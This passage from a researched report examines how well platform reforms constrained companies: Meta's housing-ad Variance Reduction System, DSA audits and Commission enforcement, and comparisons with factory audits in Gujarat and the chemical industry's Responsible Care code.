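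A bigger gap in the reports is that Guidehouse received totals only for advertisements delivered with the VRS running, so they can't show how many would have met the thresholds without it. The first results also beat three of the four August targets four months early, which suggests that the initial targets weren't very ambitious.

### An independent test

Imana and colleagues made the missing comparison by running the same advertisements with and without the VRS. Leaving the label off a real housing advertisement would have broken Meta's rules, so they labelled other advertisements as housing instead. They chose six, including one for a hair product and one for golf, which they expected to reach mostly Black women and mostly white men respectively. They ran 36 pairs for a day each, spending up to $20 per advertisement, and showed them to balanced groups of Black and white voters in North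 Carolina.

The VRS reduced racial skew. The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 tests without it, but below 10% in all 18 with it, including 15 where it was below 5%. The VRS had much less room to reduce variance by gender, which was already below 5% in 15 of 18 tests without it. Meta's high coverage for sex is therefore weaker evidence that the system works than its lower coverage for race.

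The team couldn't see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the advertisements that had the VRS. This method tends to make those advertisements look closer to the target. But the racial gaps without the VRS were large and consistent enough that the method is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

With this improvement, the same budget reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. In four of six tests of the hair product advertisement, both of the groups compared saw less of it. Researchers call this levelling down, because it narrows a gap by reducing what the group that had more receives without increasing what the other group receives.

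Meta keeps the landlord's whole budget either way, so advertisers and users bear most of this loss. The team also showed that the loss was avoidable. They split a $20 budget equally between Black men, Black women, white men and white women and ran a separate campaign for each group. In the large majority of tests, this reached more people in every group than the VRS did, for the same money. Ordinary housing advertisers aren't allowed to target by race or sex, but Meta could divide the budget for them using the estimates it already makes.

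These figures have limits. The advertisements were small, and none was for a home. Each pair ran on two separate audiences to keep the advertisements from competing with each other, so rival advertisers could have affected some of the prices. The housing label may also change other parts of delivery, so the VRS may not account for the whole increase in cost.

### Where the law applied and where it didn't

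Meta also volunteered to use the VRS for job and credit advertisements. It announced this plan in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (July 2023), which also reported that the company had passed its first review for housing. No court set targets for the job and credit advertisements, and no reviewer checked them.

Imana and colleagues tested the difference by running the hair advertisement under each label:

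| Label on the advertisement | Share of impressions that went to Black users |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The team estimated that 42% of the eligible audience was Black. The variance stayed above 10% for the job and credit versions, which is outside the main limit for housing. The test was small, with one advertisement and three repetitions, but it comes close to a comparison that evaluations of reforms usually lack. The company, software and advertisement were the same, and the main known difference was the legal duty. The result suggests that the settlement constrained Meta, and that Meta would have done much less without enforceable targets.

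The settlement covered only advertisements shown in the United States, but there is similar evidence from Europe. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found in a non-binding ruling that Facebook's algorithm discriminated by gender when it showed job advertisements to Dutch users.

### Gaps in the settlement

Even for housing, Meta could have met every target while doing little for users, because the settlement's targets were based on impressions rather than the number of people reached. Imana and colleagues point out that an advertisement shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have no variance.

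The targets also gave every advertisement above the minimum size the same weight, however many people saw it. Meta could miss the 10% limit for race on 19% of larger advertisements, and nothing prevented it from choosing the ones with the most impressions. Using data on nearly 33,000 political advertisements, the team calculated that the largest 19% received 79% of all impressions. There is no evidence that Meta exploited this, but Guidehouse's checks weren't designed to detect it.

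*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), an explainer based on the same study, adds that the VRS covers only race and sex. The Fair Housing Act also bans discrimination by religion, disability, family status and national origin, and the government had accused Meta of discriminating on all of these grounds. The VRS would do nothing, for example, if Facebook rarely showed ads for flats to parents with young children.

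Ebadolahi also argues that the VRS's goal shouldn't depend on earlier ad delivery. The VRS compares an advertisement's audience with the people its advertiser chose to target, weighted by how many advertisements Meta recently showed them. If a landlord targets an area that is 95% white, the VRS will steer delivery toward an audience that is about 95% white.

### After June 2026

Meta's duty to run the VRS, meet the targets and pay a reviewer ended when the settlement expired on 27 June 2026. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced whether the system is still running. Meta had good reasons to keep it, since the engineering was finished and advertisers were paying most of the running cost. But advertisers would get cheaper results without it, and Meta could weaken it without anyone outside noticing.

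A month after the settlement ended, *Introducing Graph API v26.0 and Marketing API v26.0* (Farah and Jain, 2026) still listed housing among the special categories that advertisers must declare to Meta, but it didn't mention the VRS. It also announced new rules for Advantage+ Audience, a tool that lets Meta's software look for people beyond those the advertiser suggests. The tool is on by default for new housing campaigns unless the advertiser sets narrow limits, in which case the advertiser must choose whether to use it. As Meta's software chooses more of the audience, limits on advertisers' choices protect users less, and it matters more whether the software delivers ads fairly.

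The threat of another federal lawsuit has also weakened. The government's promise not to sue Meta over these practices during the settlement has expired, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to disparate impact cases, the most natural way to challenge an algorithm that discriminates without anyone intending it. Private groups can still sue under the Fair Housing Act.

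Even the settlement's last two years are hard to judge, because the newest results on the Justice Department's case page cover May to August 2024. The department last updated the page in January 2025. Outsiders could still find out whether the VRS is working, because Imana and colleagues used only tools available to any advertiser. Repeating their 36 paired tests would cost at most about $1,440 in advertising.

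## Yearly audits required by European law (2023 to 2026)

Guidehouse could check Meta's housing advertisements against fixed numbers. The firms that audit the largest platforms under the DSA have a harder job because they must judge compliance with dozens of duties, many of them vague. For example, a platform must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks such as harm to public health or elections.

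### How a DSA audit works

Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU need an audit every year. The Commission named the first 19 such services in April 2023, including Facebook, TikTok, Google Search, AliExpress and Wikipedia, and their duties began that August. Each service hires its own auditor, but under the DSA the auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the audit in the previous year, can't accept a fee that depends on the result, and can't stay for more than ten years in a row.

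The auditor gives an opinion on each duty. The opinion is positive if the company complied, negative if it didn't, and "positive with comments" if it complied but the auditor recommends minor improvements. If the auditor reaches no conclusion, it issues a disclaimer and has to explain why.

Each audit also gives an overall opinion, but it carries little information because a single negative opinion on any duty makes it negative. A service with 50 duties and an independent 6% chance of failing each one would fail overall about 95% of the time (1 − 0.94⁵⁰). In the second round, only 6% of opinions on individual duties were negative, but 19 of 23 services got a negative overall opinion, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

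A company has one month to respond to the auditor's recommendations. It must either describe how it will carry them out or justify its refusal and describe any alternative measures. It later publishes this response along with the audit. It can therefore reject every recommendation without breaking the audit rules, as long as it gives reasons.

The Commission conducts its own investigations. It can request information, open formal proceedings and send the company preliminary findings. It can then accept commitments from the company and make them binding, or decide that the company broke the law and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The audit result doesn't determine whether the Commission fines the company.

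### What the first auditors checked

EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the four largest accounting firms, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, which the companies published in late 2024. Albert reviewed all 19 reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* He found that auditors mostly checked procedures when they examined systemic risks, the broad harms to society that a platform must assess and reduce. They confirmed that a platform had a documented process for assessing risks and had matched the risks to countermeasures, but mostly didn't judge whether it had found the right risks or whether the countermeasures worked.

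A platform must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a "critical impact". The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search all recommended clearer internal rules about when such an assessment is needed. They did not identify any feature that lacked a required assessment.

The auditors also let companies interpret the law. Holznagel points out in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that EY's contract with Meta ruled out opinions on legal interpretation. The DSA requires platforms to decide appeals in a "timely" way, which Facebook defined as within 72 hours. It also requires them to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, and Facebook set the threshold at seven violations in a year, followed by a 24-hour block. EY measured Facebook against the company's own definitions, a weakness that PricewaterhouseCoopers' earlier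 privacy assessments shared. Publishing the definitions was still useful, because outsiders can now dispute them.

This approach missed at least one serious problem. The DSA requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Facebook and Instagram offered one but didn't save users' choice, so they had to keep selecting it. Holznagel found no objection to this in EY's reports. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choice.

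### Why auditors withheld opinions

In the first round, auditors issued disclaimers on systemic risk for four services that the Commission was investigating: AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. EY withheld its conclusions on 14 provisions in total for Facebook, including some on reporting illegal content, appeals and the protection of minors. KPMG did the same on six provisions for TikTok.

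The auditors were following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry body to which all three firms belong. They argued that the Commission might have important evidence they hadn't seen, which could contradict their conclusions. They also had reason to avoid a conflict with the Commission, since a mistaken opinion could damage their reputation or expose them to legal claims. Albert thinks this was the unstated reason for the guidance.

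Holznagel objects that the DSA doesn't exempt a duty from audit when the Commission is investigating it. Auditors can remove sensitive material from the public report, so confidentiality is no reason to leave a duty unaudited. EY also couldn't blame a lack of access, because it wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. Companies have a limited right not to incriminate themselves, but the auditors didn't rely on it.

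Holznagel has the better argument. Someone else may always have better evidence, but auditors can deal with that by stating what their opinion is based on. The fear of liability is more reasonable, but lawmakers could address it by protecting auditors who reach an honest conclusion on the evidence available. When auditors withhold opinions, the public is left, possibly for years, without an outside judgment on the duties a company is most likely to have breached.

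### X replaces its auditor

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, judged whether X had met its systemic-risk duties even though the Commission had opened an investigation into X's handling of those risks in December 2023. Holznagel recommends this approach. FTI gave X two negative opinions, one on how the company analysed the causes of risk and one on how it reduced risk. X was the only service to receive a negative opinion on systemic risk in the first round of audits.

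FTI found that X had not properly examined how its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data contributed to risk. X claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but didn't produce it. Under its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, X leaves up more borderline posts but shows them to fewer people. FTI criticised X for counting this policy only as a safeguard, without also considering the danger of leaving the posts up.

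X declined to carry out these recommendations, arguing that the law was uncertain and that the Commission might eventually disagree with FTI. For the second round it hired another auditor, BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. BDO followed the group's guidance and reached no conclusion on the points under investigation.

X's motive for changing auditors isn't public. It may have been innocent, since some EU rules require companies to change auditors periodically, and AliExpress also changed its auditor that year. But the other 17 services from the first round kept theirs, and X dropped the only firm that had failed a platform on systemic risk. FTI doesn't seem to have been generally hostile to X, which says FTI gave it a favourable report as its assessor under the FTC's privacy order. The change removed an unfavourable judgment from X's next audit without requiring X to fix anything.

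### How the auditors tested algorithms

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how auditors examined the same three duties at four platforms in the first round. Two of the researchers read each report independently, and the team recorded its methods, evidence, stated limits and conclusions. The table summarises their findings.

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
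|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the settings existed and were easy to find | Couldn't confirm that the settings had worked throughout the period |
| Don't use profiling to target advertisements at known minors | Reported that YouTube sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures | Accepted the age that users had stated; Meta showed no advertisements to those it identified as minors | Left TikTok's ability to determine age unexamined, because of a disclaimer on a related duty |
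| Don't target advertisements using sensitive data, such as health | Checked that advertisers could choose only from an approved list | Relied on a contract that assigned responsibility for the data | Tested whether the system blocked banned keywords |

Several of these checks could miss a serious violation. A child who claims to be 30 would pass Meta's test, for example. A keyword filter would stop an advertiser from typing "diabetes" but not from reaching people with diabetes through other interests they share.

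Solarova and colleagues also noticed that TikTok got negative conclusions where KPMG admitted it couldn't verify something, while YouTube got positive ones based on claims without figures. If this is common, a platform does better with an auditor that is less open about the limits of its tests. But the sample is too small to show this. KPMG audited only one of the four platforms, so the difference could reflect a stricter auditor or a worse platform. The researchers saw only the public reports, and the confidential versions may describe better tests.

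They recommend that auditors simulate users and observe what the algorithm does. An auditor could create accounts for fictional 15-year-olds, give each a different interest and see whether the advertisements matched those interests. ProPublica took a similarly direct approach when it bought test advertisements on Facebook. Such tests can expose errors that a review of documents would miss. Earlier research that the team cites included TikTok accounts that had never commented on anything. For 34% of the videos shown to these accounts, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for the recommendation.

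### The second round

The second set of reports came out in late November 2025. KPMG compared 23 of them with the first round and concluded that results were steadily improving. Positive opinions on individual duties rose from 72% to 79%, and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG also audits platforms, including TikTok and AliExpress in the first round, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the audits work.

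KPMG also appears to have left duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion out of these percentages, which makes the companies look better. Suppose an auditor gives 90 positive and 10 negative opinions one year, then reaches no conclusion on those 10 duties the next. The negative share falls from 10% to zero although the company has changed nothing. Something similar happened at X, which had no negative opinions on individual duties in the second round because BDO hadn't judged the disputed ones.

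Some of the improvement may be real. The share of negative opinions on whether platforms gave users proper reasons for removing their posts fell from 26% to 5%. For public advertising archives, it fell from roughly 63% to 19%. Auditors can check such duties fairly easily, and companies can meet them without changing their business, so the first audits may well have helped. But the Commission was investigating several companies' advertising archives at the same time, so the audits may not explain all of the improvement.

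Other results got worse. When someone reports illegal content, the platform must promptly tell them what it decided and how to appeal. Negative audit opinions on this duty rose from 15% to 43%. Wikipedia went from no negative opinions to the highest share of any service, with the same auditor. The figures don't show whether conduct got worse or testing got stricter.

Stripchat, a pornography site, received the only fully positive audit, but within months the Commission preliminarily found it in breach of the DSA.

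### Pornhub and the third round

Companies began publishing the third round of reports in late 2026, though some reports had not appeared by 1 December. According to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), most companies in this round compared their protection of children with guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025. Snapchat, for example, added the recruitment of children into crime to its list of risks. This suggests that clear guidance from a regulator can change what companies assess, though not necessarily how they treat children.

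Companies can still describe a risk in a way that avoids their own part in it. The Commission is investigating whether X's chatbot, Grok, produced sexual images of people without their consent. In its new risk assessment, X acknowledges that AI makes such images cheaper to produce, but it mostly discusses images made elsewhere.

A clear negative audit finding did not persuade Pornhub to verify ages across its site. FTI, which also audits Pornhub, found in the second round that the site was failing to protect minors. Users could enter by clicking to confirm that they were over 18. In its next risk assessment, Pornhub again refused to verify ages, arguing that doing so would drive people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. FTI rejected the argument and gave the site a second negative opinion on the same duty.

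Pornhub's concern about other sites is reasonable, since a child who can't enter Pornhub can easily find a smaller site with fewer safeguards. But that would be a reason to require age checks on every site, not to exempt one of the largest. FTI had no power to enforce its advice, so Pornhub could refuse it for a second year.

### What did move companies

The Commission had more success, although it was often slow. The table compares the published audits with the Commission's actions on the same services.

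| Service | Audit result | Commission action | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite | No audit published yet | Opened proceedings over a rewards programme, April 2024 | Suspended it within two days, then withdrew it from the EU |
| AliExpress | Disclaimers on systemic risk, first round | Accepted binding commitments in June 2025; imposed a €550 million fine in July 2026 | Promised to improve its systems; plans to appeal the fine |
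| Temu | None published by December 2025 | €200 million fine, May 2026 | Promised stronger action in a plan the Commission backed in October |
| Facebook | No conclusion on several reporting and appeal duties, first round | Preliminary findings, October 2025 | Made commitments that became binding in November 2026 |
| Stripchat | Fully positive, second round | Preliminary findings, 2026 | Offered commitments |
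| Pornhub | Negative on protecting minors, second and third rounds | Preliminary findings, 2026 | Offered commitments |

TikTok Lite is the clearest case. In April 2024 TikTok launched this simplified version of its app in France and Spain. Users earned points for activities such as watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as gift vouchers. TikTok hadn't first assessed whether the rewards programme might encourage addictive use, especially among children. On 22 April the Commission opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the programme. TikTok suspended it two days later. In August TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch a substitute that would get around the commitment.

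TikTok's promise to withdraw the programme was a real constraint, because the company had just launched it to attract users and almost certainly wouldn't have withdrawn it that month on its own. The promise also has no end date. The loss to TikTok was limited because the programme was new and ran in only two EU countries. A yearly audit could hardly have achieved the same thing, because auditors review a period that has already passed. The first audit of TikTok came out seven months after the launch and included a disclaimer on the duty to assess risks.

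The AliExpress case was much slower. The Commission began investigating in March 2024, and the conduct it punished lasted until at least June 2025. The Commission found that AliExpress had failed to properly assess the risk of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products on its marketplace and to take effective measures against them (*Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Among other things, the company hadn't realistically assessed whether it had enough staff to review suspicious products, Cyprus Mail (2026) reported. In its first audit of AliExpress, KPMG had given no opinion on these duties.

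AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and claimed it had already made significant improvements (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*). The company plans to appeal, DW reported. The fine is the largest so far under the DSA, but it is only about 0.5% of the yearly revenue of Alibaba, AliExpress's owner. The order to fix the problems may matter more, since the Commission can impose further payments if AliExpress ignores it. The company had until 20 October to submit an action plan. Because the fine covers earlier conduct, it can't show whether the June 2025 commitments have made shopping on AliExpress safer.

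Temu was fined over the kind of risk assessment that many first-round auditors had accepted. The assessment relied on general information about online shopping and didn't examine, for example, whether Temu's own recommendations promoted illegal products. This account comes from Sarah K's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026), written for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate. Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026) reports that the Commission has backed Temu's plan to correct the violations, but Temu has yet to carry it out.

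Meta has also committed to making it easier for Facebook and Instagram users to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, the commitments became binding on 30 November 2026, and Meta has four months to carry them out. The process took more than a year from the preliminary findings, but the change would affect anyone in the EU who reports a post.

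The Commission has also begun to challenge features that would be costly for companies to give up. In 2026 it issued preliminary findings against TikTok, Facebook and Instagram over infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. In another case it called Meta's assessment of the risk to children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary". The auditors had been much less critical of such features. In the second round, only one service got a negative opinion under the DSA's separate ban on manipulative design, partly because of infinite scrolling. But the Commission's preliminary findings are accusations that a company can answer, and they don't oblige it to change anything.

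Comparing the auditors with the Commission is somewhat unfair, because auditors examine every large service each year, while the Commission picks cases in which it suspects a violation. The Commission is too slow to replace the auditors. By KPMG's count, it had opened 15 investigations by the end of 2025 and concluded three. Its first fine on X, that December, covered only transparency duties and did not resolve the questions about systemic risk that FTI had answered a year earlier.

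Pornhub allows a closer comparison because FTI and the Commission raised the same problem with it. The Commission opened its investigation in May 2025 and later issued preliminary findings against Pornhub and three other sites, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos. By November 2026 the four had offered coordinated commitments to address the Commission's concerns. *Az Európai Bizottsággal alkudoznak a nagy pornóoldalak, hogy elkerüljék a nagyobb bírságokat* (Urfi, 2026) reports that EU officials told the Financial Times the Commission considered the offer insufficient and was negotiating for more. The sites still expect to be fined for their past conduct and are negotiating the amount.

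## Which features went with real change

Pornhub and at least one other company ignored outside advice until someone who could punish them stepped in. But the FTC could punish Facebook from 2012 and still didn't prevent the Cambridge Analytica scandal, so the presence of an enforcer can't fully explain why companies changed their conduct.

The table compares the reforms on six features that might matter. Many of the entries are judgment calls. For example, "Partly" under evidence covers cases where outside reviewers worked largely from the company's own data.

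| Reform | Specified, measurable outcome | Enforcer who can punish | Evidence the company doesn't control | Overseer it can't replace | Reach into profitable decisions | Duration | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Network Initiative (2008) | No | No | Partly | No | Rarely | Open-ended | One documented change, at Yahoo |
| Voluntary transparency reports (2010) | No | Only for deception | No | No | No | Until the company stops | Little |
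| First FTC orders (2011–2012) | No | Yes | Little | The FTC | Little | 20 years | Little before 2018 |
| Irish audit of Facebook (2011–2012) | Specific changes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | One audit | Facial recognition off in the EU |
| Airbnb's review and Project Lighthouse (2016) | Measured, but no public target | California, from 2017 | Partly | No | Partly | Open-ended | Smaller racial gap in bookings |
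| Four advisory panels (2016–2022) | No | No | No | No | Only at Axon | Nine days to six years | Only at Axon |
| Facebook's civil rights audit (2018) | No | No | Partly | No | No | Two years | New staff and narrow rules |
| First housing settlement (2019) | Specific limits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Extended to 2026 | Less targeting, but skewed delivery |
| Second FTC order, Facebook (2019) | Specific bans only | Yes | Partly | The FTC | Only the bans | 20 years | Bans apparently obeyed, reviews unclear |
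| Oversight Board (2020) | Only for single posts | No | Partly | Partly | Rarely | Funded through 2028 | Rulings followed, some policies changed |
| Second FTC order, Twitter (2022) | Few specifics | Yes | Partly | The FTC | Little | 20 years | Some restraint under Musk |
| Second housing settlement (2022) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Justice Department and judge | Yes | Four years | Less racial skew |
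| DSA reports and database (2023) | No | Yes | No | The Commission | No | No end date | Better data from some platforms |
| DSA audits (2023) | No | Not the auditor | Partly | No | Little | No end date | Mostly better procedures |
| Commission cases under the DSA (2023) | Varies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Until resolved | TikTok Lite's rewards withdrawn, elsewhere mostly promises |

The clearest examples of costly changes came from the Irish audit, the two housing settlements and the TikTok Lite case. In all four, someone with legal power demanded a specific change to a product. Reforms without an enforcer mostly led to changes that cost the company little or even made it money, with Axon's board as the main exception. But this comparison can't show which feature caused the change. Research on factories comes closer to showing cause, because researchers can study hundreds of factories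 and some could assign a reform at random.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, as platforms do under the DSA. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, compared with ten under the DSA, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and doing the work properly at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

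In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year experiment that they ran with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system:

1. Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers picked at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
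3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end, the researchers also sent the same colleges to a sample of those plants, without warning the auditors. Auditors under the old system had reported 7% of readings for particles in boiler smoke as above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, the old system's auditors falsely passed about 29% of readings. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

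Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more violations at the plants with the new rules. The improvement therefore came mainly from the auditors' incentives, not from selecting more honest firms.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose only about 3 percentage points, from 57%, and that increase could easily be due to chance.

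Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator penalized plants. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant's reading was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where the reading was over ten times the limit. Plants seem to have responded to accurate evidence mainly when it was likely to bring a severe penalty.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't assign its timing at random. A few extremely dirty plants account for part of the fall in pollution. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the estimated fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

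The results may not carry over fully to platforms. Two laboratories can test the same waste water and compare results, but two auditors could reasonably disagree about whether a platform's measures against election risks are "effective". The finding about independence rules probably does carry over. Gujarat limited how long an auditor could work for the same client and threatened to punish false reports, yet auditors still wrote reports that suited their clients.

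### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the chemical industry. The industry's main US trade association responded with Responsible Care, a code that its members ratified in October 1989. The code contained more than 100 management practices but no targets for emissions. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed their own progress, and the association had expelled no one for falling short.

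In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether the code reduced pollution. They tracked the toxic emissions that US law requires plants to report, weighted by how dangerous each chemical was, at 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. Members then improved no faster than non-members, and in some tests more slowly. The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the evidence that the code didn't help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

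Over the same decade, the whole chemical industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. A member of Responsible Care could therefore have truthfully reported a large reduction and presented it as proof that the program worked. Researchers could compare members with non-members only because the government collected the same data from all of them. No government does this for most of what platforms do.

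King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with US nuclear power, where a government regulator backed the industry body. That body twice passed its findings about a plant to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Nuclear power also had far fewer companies and less competition, so the regulator may not explain all of the difference between the two industries.

Responsible Care probably did better on accidents than on routine emissions. Estimates for 1988 to 2001 range from about 0.7 to 3 fewer accidents a year for every 100 plants. An explosion destroys the company's own property and stops production, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. A voluntary code could therefore plausibly reduce accidents without reducing emissions.

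### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see which ones followed through on formal commitments to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. They were less likely to if they had a poor compliance record or had made the commitment under an explicit threat of punishment.

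The same researchers found a similar result in a self-policing programme at the US Environmental Protection Agency. Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) reports that facilities that joined had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution on average, and that regulators inspected them less. Both effects appeared only at facilities with clean records.

These findings are discouraging for platforms, because most of their reforms followed a scandal and many also followed a threat. Facebook was already under an FTC order when it commissioned its civil rights audit. The companies that most need reform may be the least likely to reform voluntarily.

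The Commission's threat worked within days in the TikTok Lite case, which seems to conflict with the finding about threats. But TikTok had to take a single step that anyone could verify. Self-policing takes years of effort that outsiders can hardly see, and a company that promises it only to escape punishment has little reason to continue once the danger has passed. The studies were also observational, so the facilities that regulators threatened may have differed in other ways from those they left alone.

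### Targets and punishment

The best evidence from platforms that measurable targets go with real change comes from the second housing settlement. In a small test, Meta's software corrected racial skew much better where the company had to meet fixed numbers than where it made the corrections voluntarily. Responsible Care is also consistent with this pattern, since it required procedures but let each company choose its own goals.

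The TikTok Lite case shows that a demand can work without a number if it is specific. Numbers can also mislead, as Facebook's 97% figure for hate speech did. A target is useful only if it measures what happens to users, and it works better if someone outside the company chooses it.

Evidence from Gujarat strongly supports enforcement, since plants there cleaned up most where punishment was likely. The 2012 Facebook order failed despite having an enforcer, but the FTC rarely acted, which made it a weak deterrent. A company that earns $200 million from a practice and sees a 10% chance of a $1 billion penalty faces an expected penalty of $100 million, so the practice is still worth continuing. Vague terms and an exception for sharing by friends further weakened the Facebook order.

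Airbnb, the usual example of change without a regulator, is a weaker example than it seems. Nobody ordered it to expand Instant Book or hide guests' photos, but it began hiding photos in October 2018, just as it reached the deadline for the improvement it had promised California. The timing may be a coincidence, but a regulator was certainly watching. The larger gains came between 2021 and 2023, after the California agreement's minimum term, from changes that also brought Airbnb more bookings. Its record suggests that a company can improve without an enforcer if the improvement also makes it money.

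### Evidence and overseers

Independent evidence exposed nearly every failure in the table. ProPublica bought advertisements, Harvard researchers wrote to Airbnb hosts, and Frances Haugen copied Facebook's internal documents. The Gujarat experiment also supports independent checking, because the package that made auditors more honest included repeated measurements.

Exposure alone often achieved little. ProPublica's first test of Facebook's housing advertisements led only to a promise that Facebook didn't keep. In Gujarat, plants that polluted slightly didn't clean up even after the regulator got better pollution readings, apparently because it seldom punished them severely. Evidence seems to work mainly by giving an enforcer, a court or a large group of customers a reason to act.

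An overseer should produce more honest evidence if the company can't replace it, which is why the Gujarat experiment assigned auditors at random. That design prevents a company from doing what X did when it switched to a new auditor, which then withheld opinions on the points its predecessor had failed. PwC's reports on Facebook also fit the idea that independence from the company matters.

Guidehouse is the main counterexample, since Meta paid it and racial skew still fell. But the Justice Department had approved the choice, and the targets left the reviewer very little to interpret. Independence probably matters more when the auditor has to exercise judgment. Even then, it isn't sufficient. After failing an audit, Pornhub kept the auditor but refused its advice, and the Oversight Board, despite its protected funding, didn't get Meta to restore its old rules on hateful content.

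### Profitable decisions and duration

Reforms that could affect a profitable decision look much more effective than those that couldn't, but the comparison is partly circular. A reform counts as a constraint only if the company gave something up, so a reform confined to paperwork could never qualify.

Comparisons within one company avoid some of that problem. Twitter's FTC order probably helped security staff restrict outside writers' access, which cost the company nothing, but it didn't slow the launch of a paid subscription. A reform can also change a profitable business and still miss one cause of the harm, as Facebook's first housing settlement did with the company's ad delivery software.

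Of the six features, duration has the weakest support. Facebook's 2012 order was supposed to last 20 years, but its privacy programme failed within the first two. TikTok gave up its rewards within days. A long term helps preserve a constraint that already works. Twitter's order still bound the company after a new owner had dismissed half the staff. Meta's duty to correct skewed housing advertisements ended after four years, which left outsiders unsure whether the system was still running.

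### How much the comparison can prove

Six features, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, but the table has only fifteen rows. Several features also tend to occur together, because a regulator that can punish usually can't be replaced and can often demand evidence. The platform cases therefore can't separate the effect of an enforcer from that of a specific target, and the housing settlement had both.

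Six of the rows concern only Facebook or Meta. The company is unusually rich and one man controls most of its votes, so penalties that would deter a smaller firm may not deter it. Journalists and researchers have also studied it far more than most companies, and it has faced far more lawsuits, so similar failures elsewhere may have gone unnoticed.

Reforms often coincided with other pressures, such as the Illinois lawsuit over facial recognition and the Commission's investigations of advertising archives. Regulators may also choose problems that are easy to measure and fix. If so, specific targets would be associated with success partly because the problems were easier to begin with.

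Better monitoring can also make a successful reform look like a failure. In Gujarat, auditors under the old system reported that 83% of readings were within the limit, while those under the new system reported about 68%. The reformed plants were cleaner, but they would look dirtier from the audit reports alone. The same caution applies to the rise in negative DSA opinions on how platforms answer reports of illegal content, and to the gaps that Facebook's assessor found under the 2019 order, because counts of violations are comparable only if the method of looking for them stays the same.

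### Can a symbolic reform become real?

Some people defend weak reforms as a first step. They argue that even a programme without enforcement puts in place staff who care about the problem, a public standard that critics can quote and a structure that a regulator can later strengthen. King and Lenox ended their paper with this hope, noting that chemical industry leaders were admitting that Responsible Care had disappointed and that the programme was moving toward outside verification.

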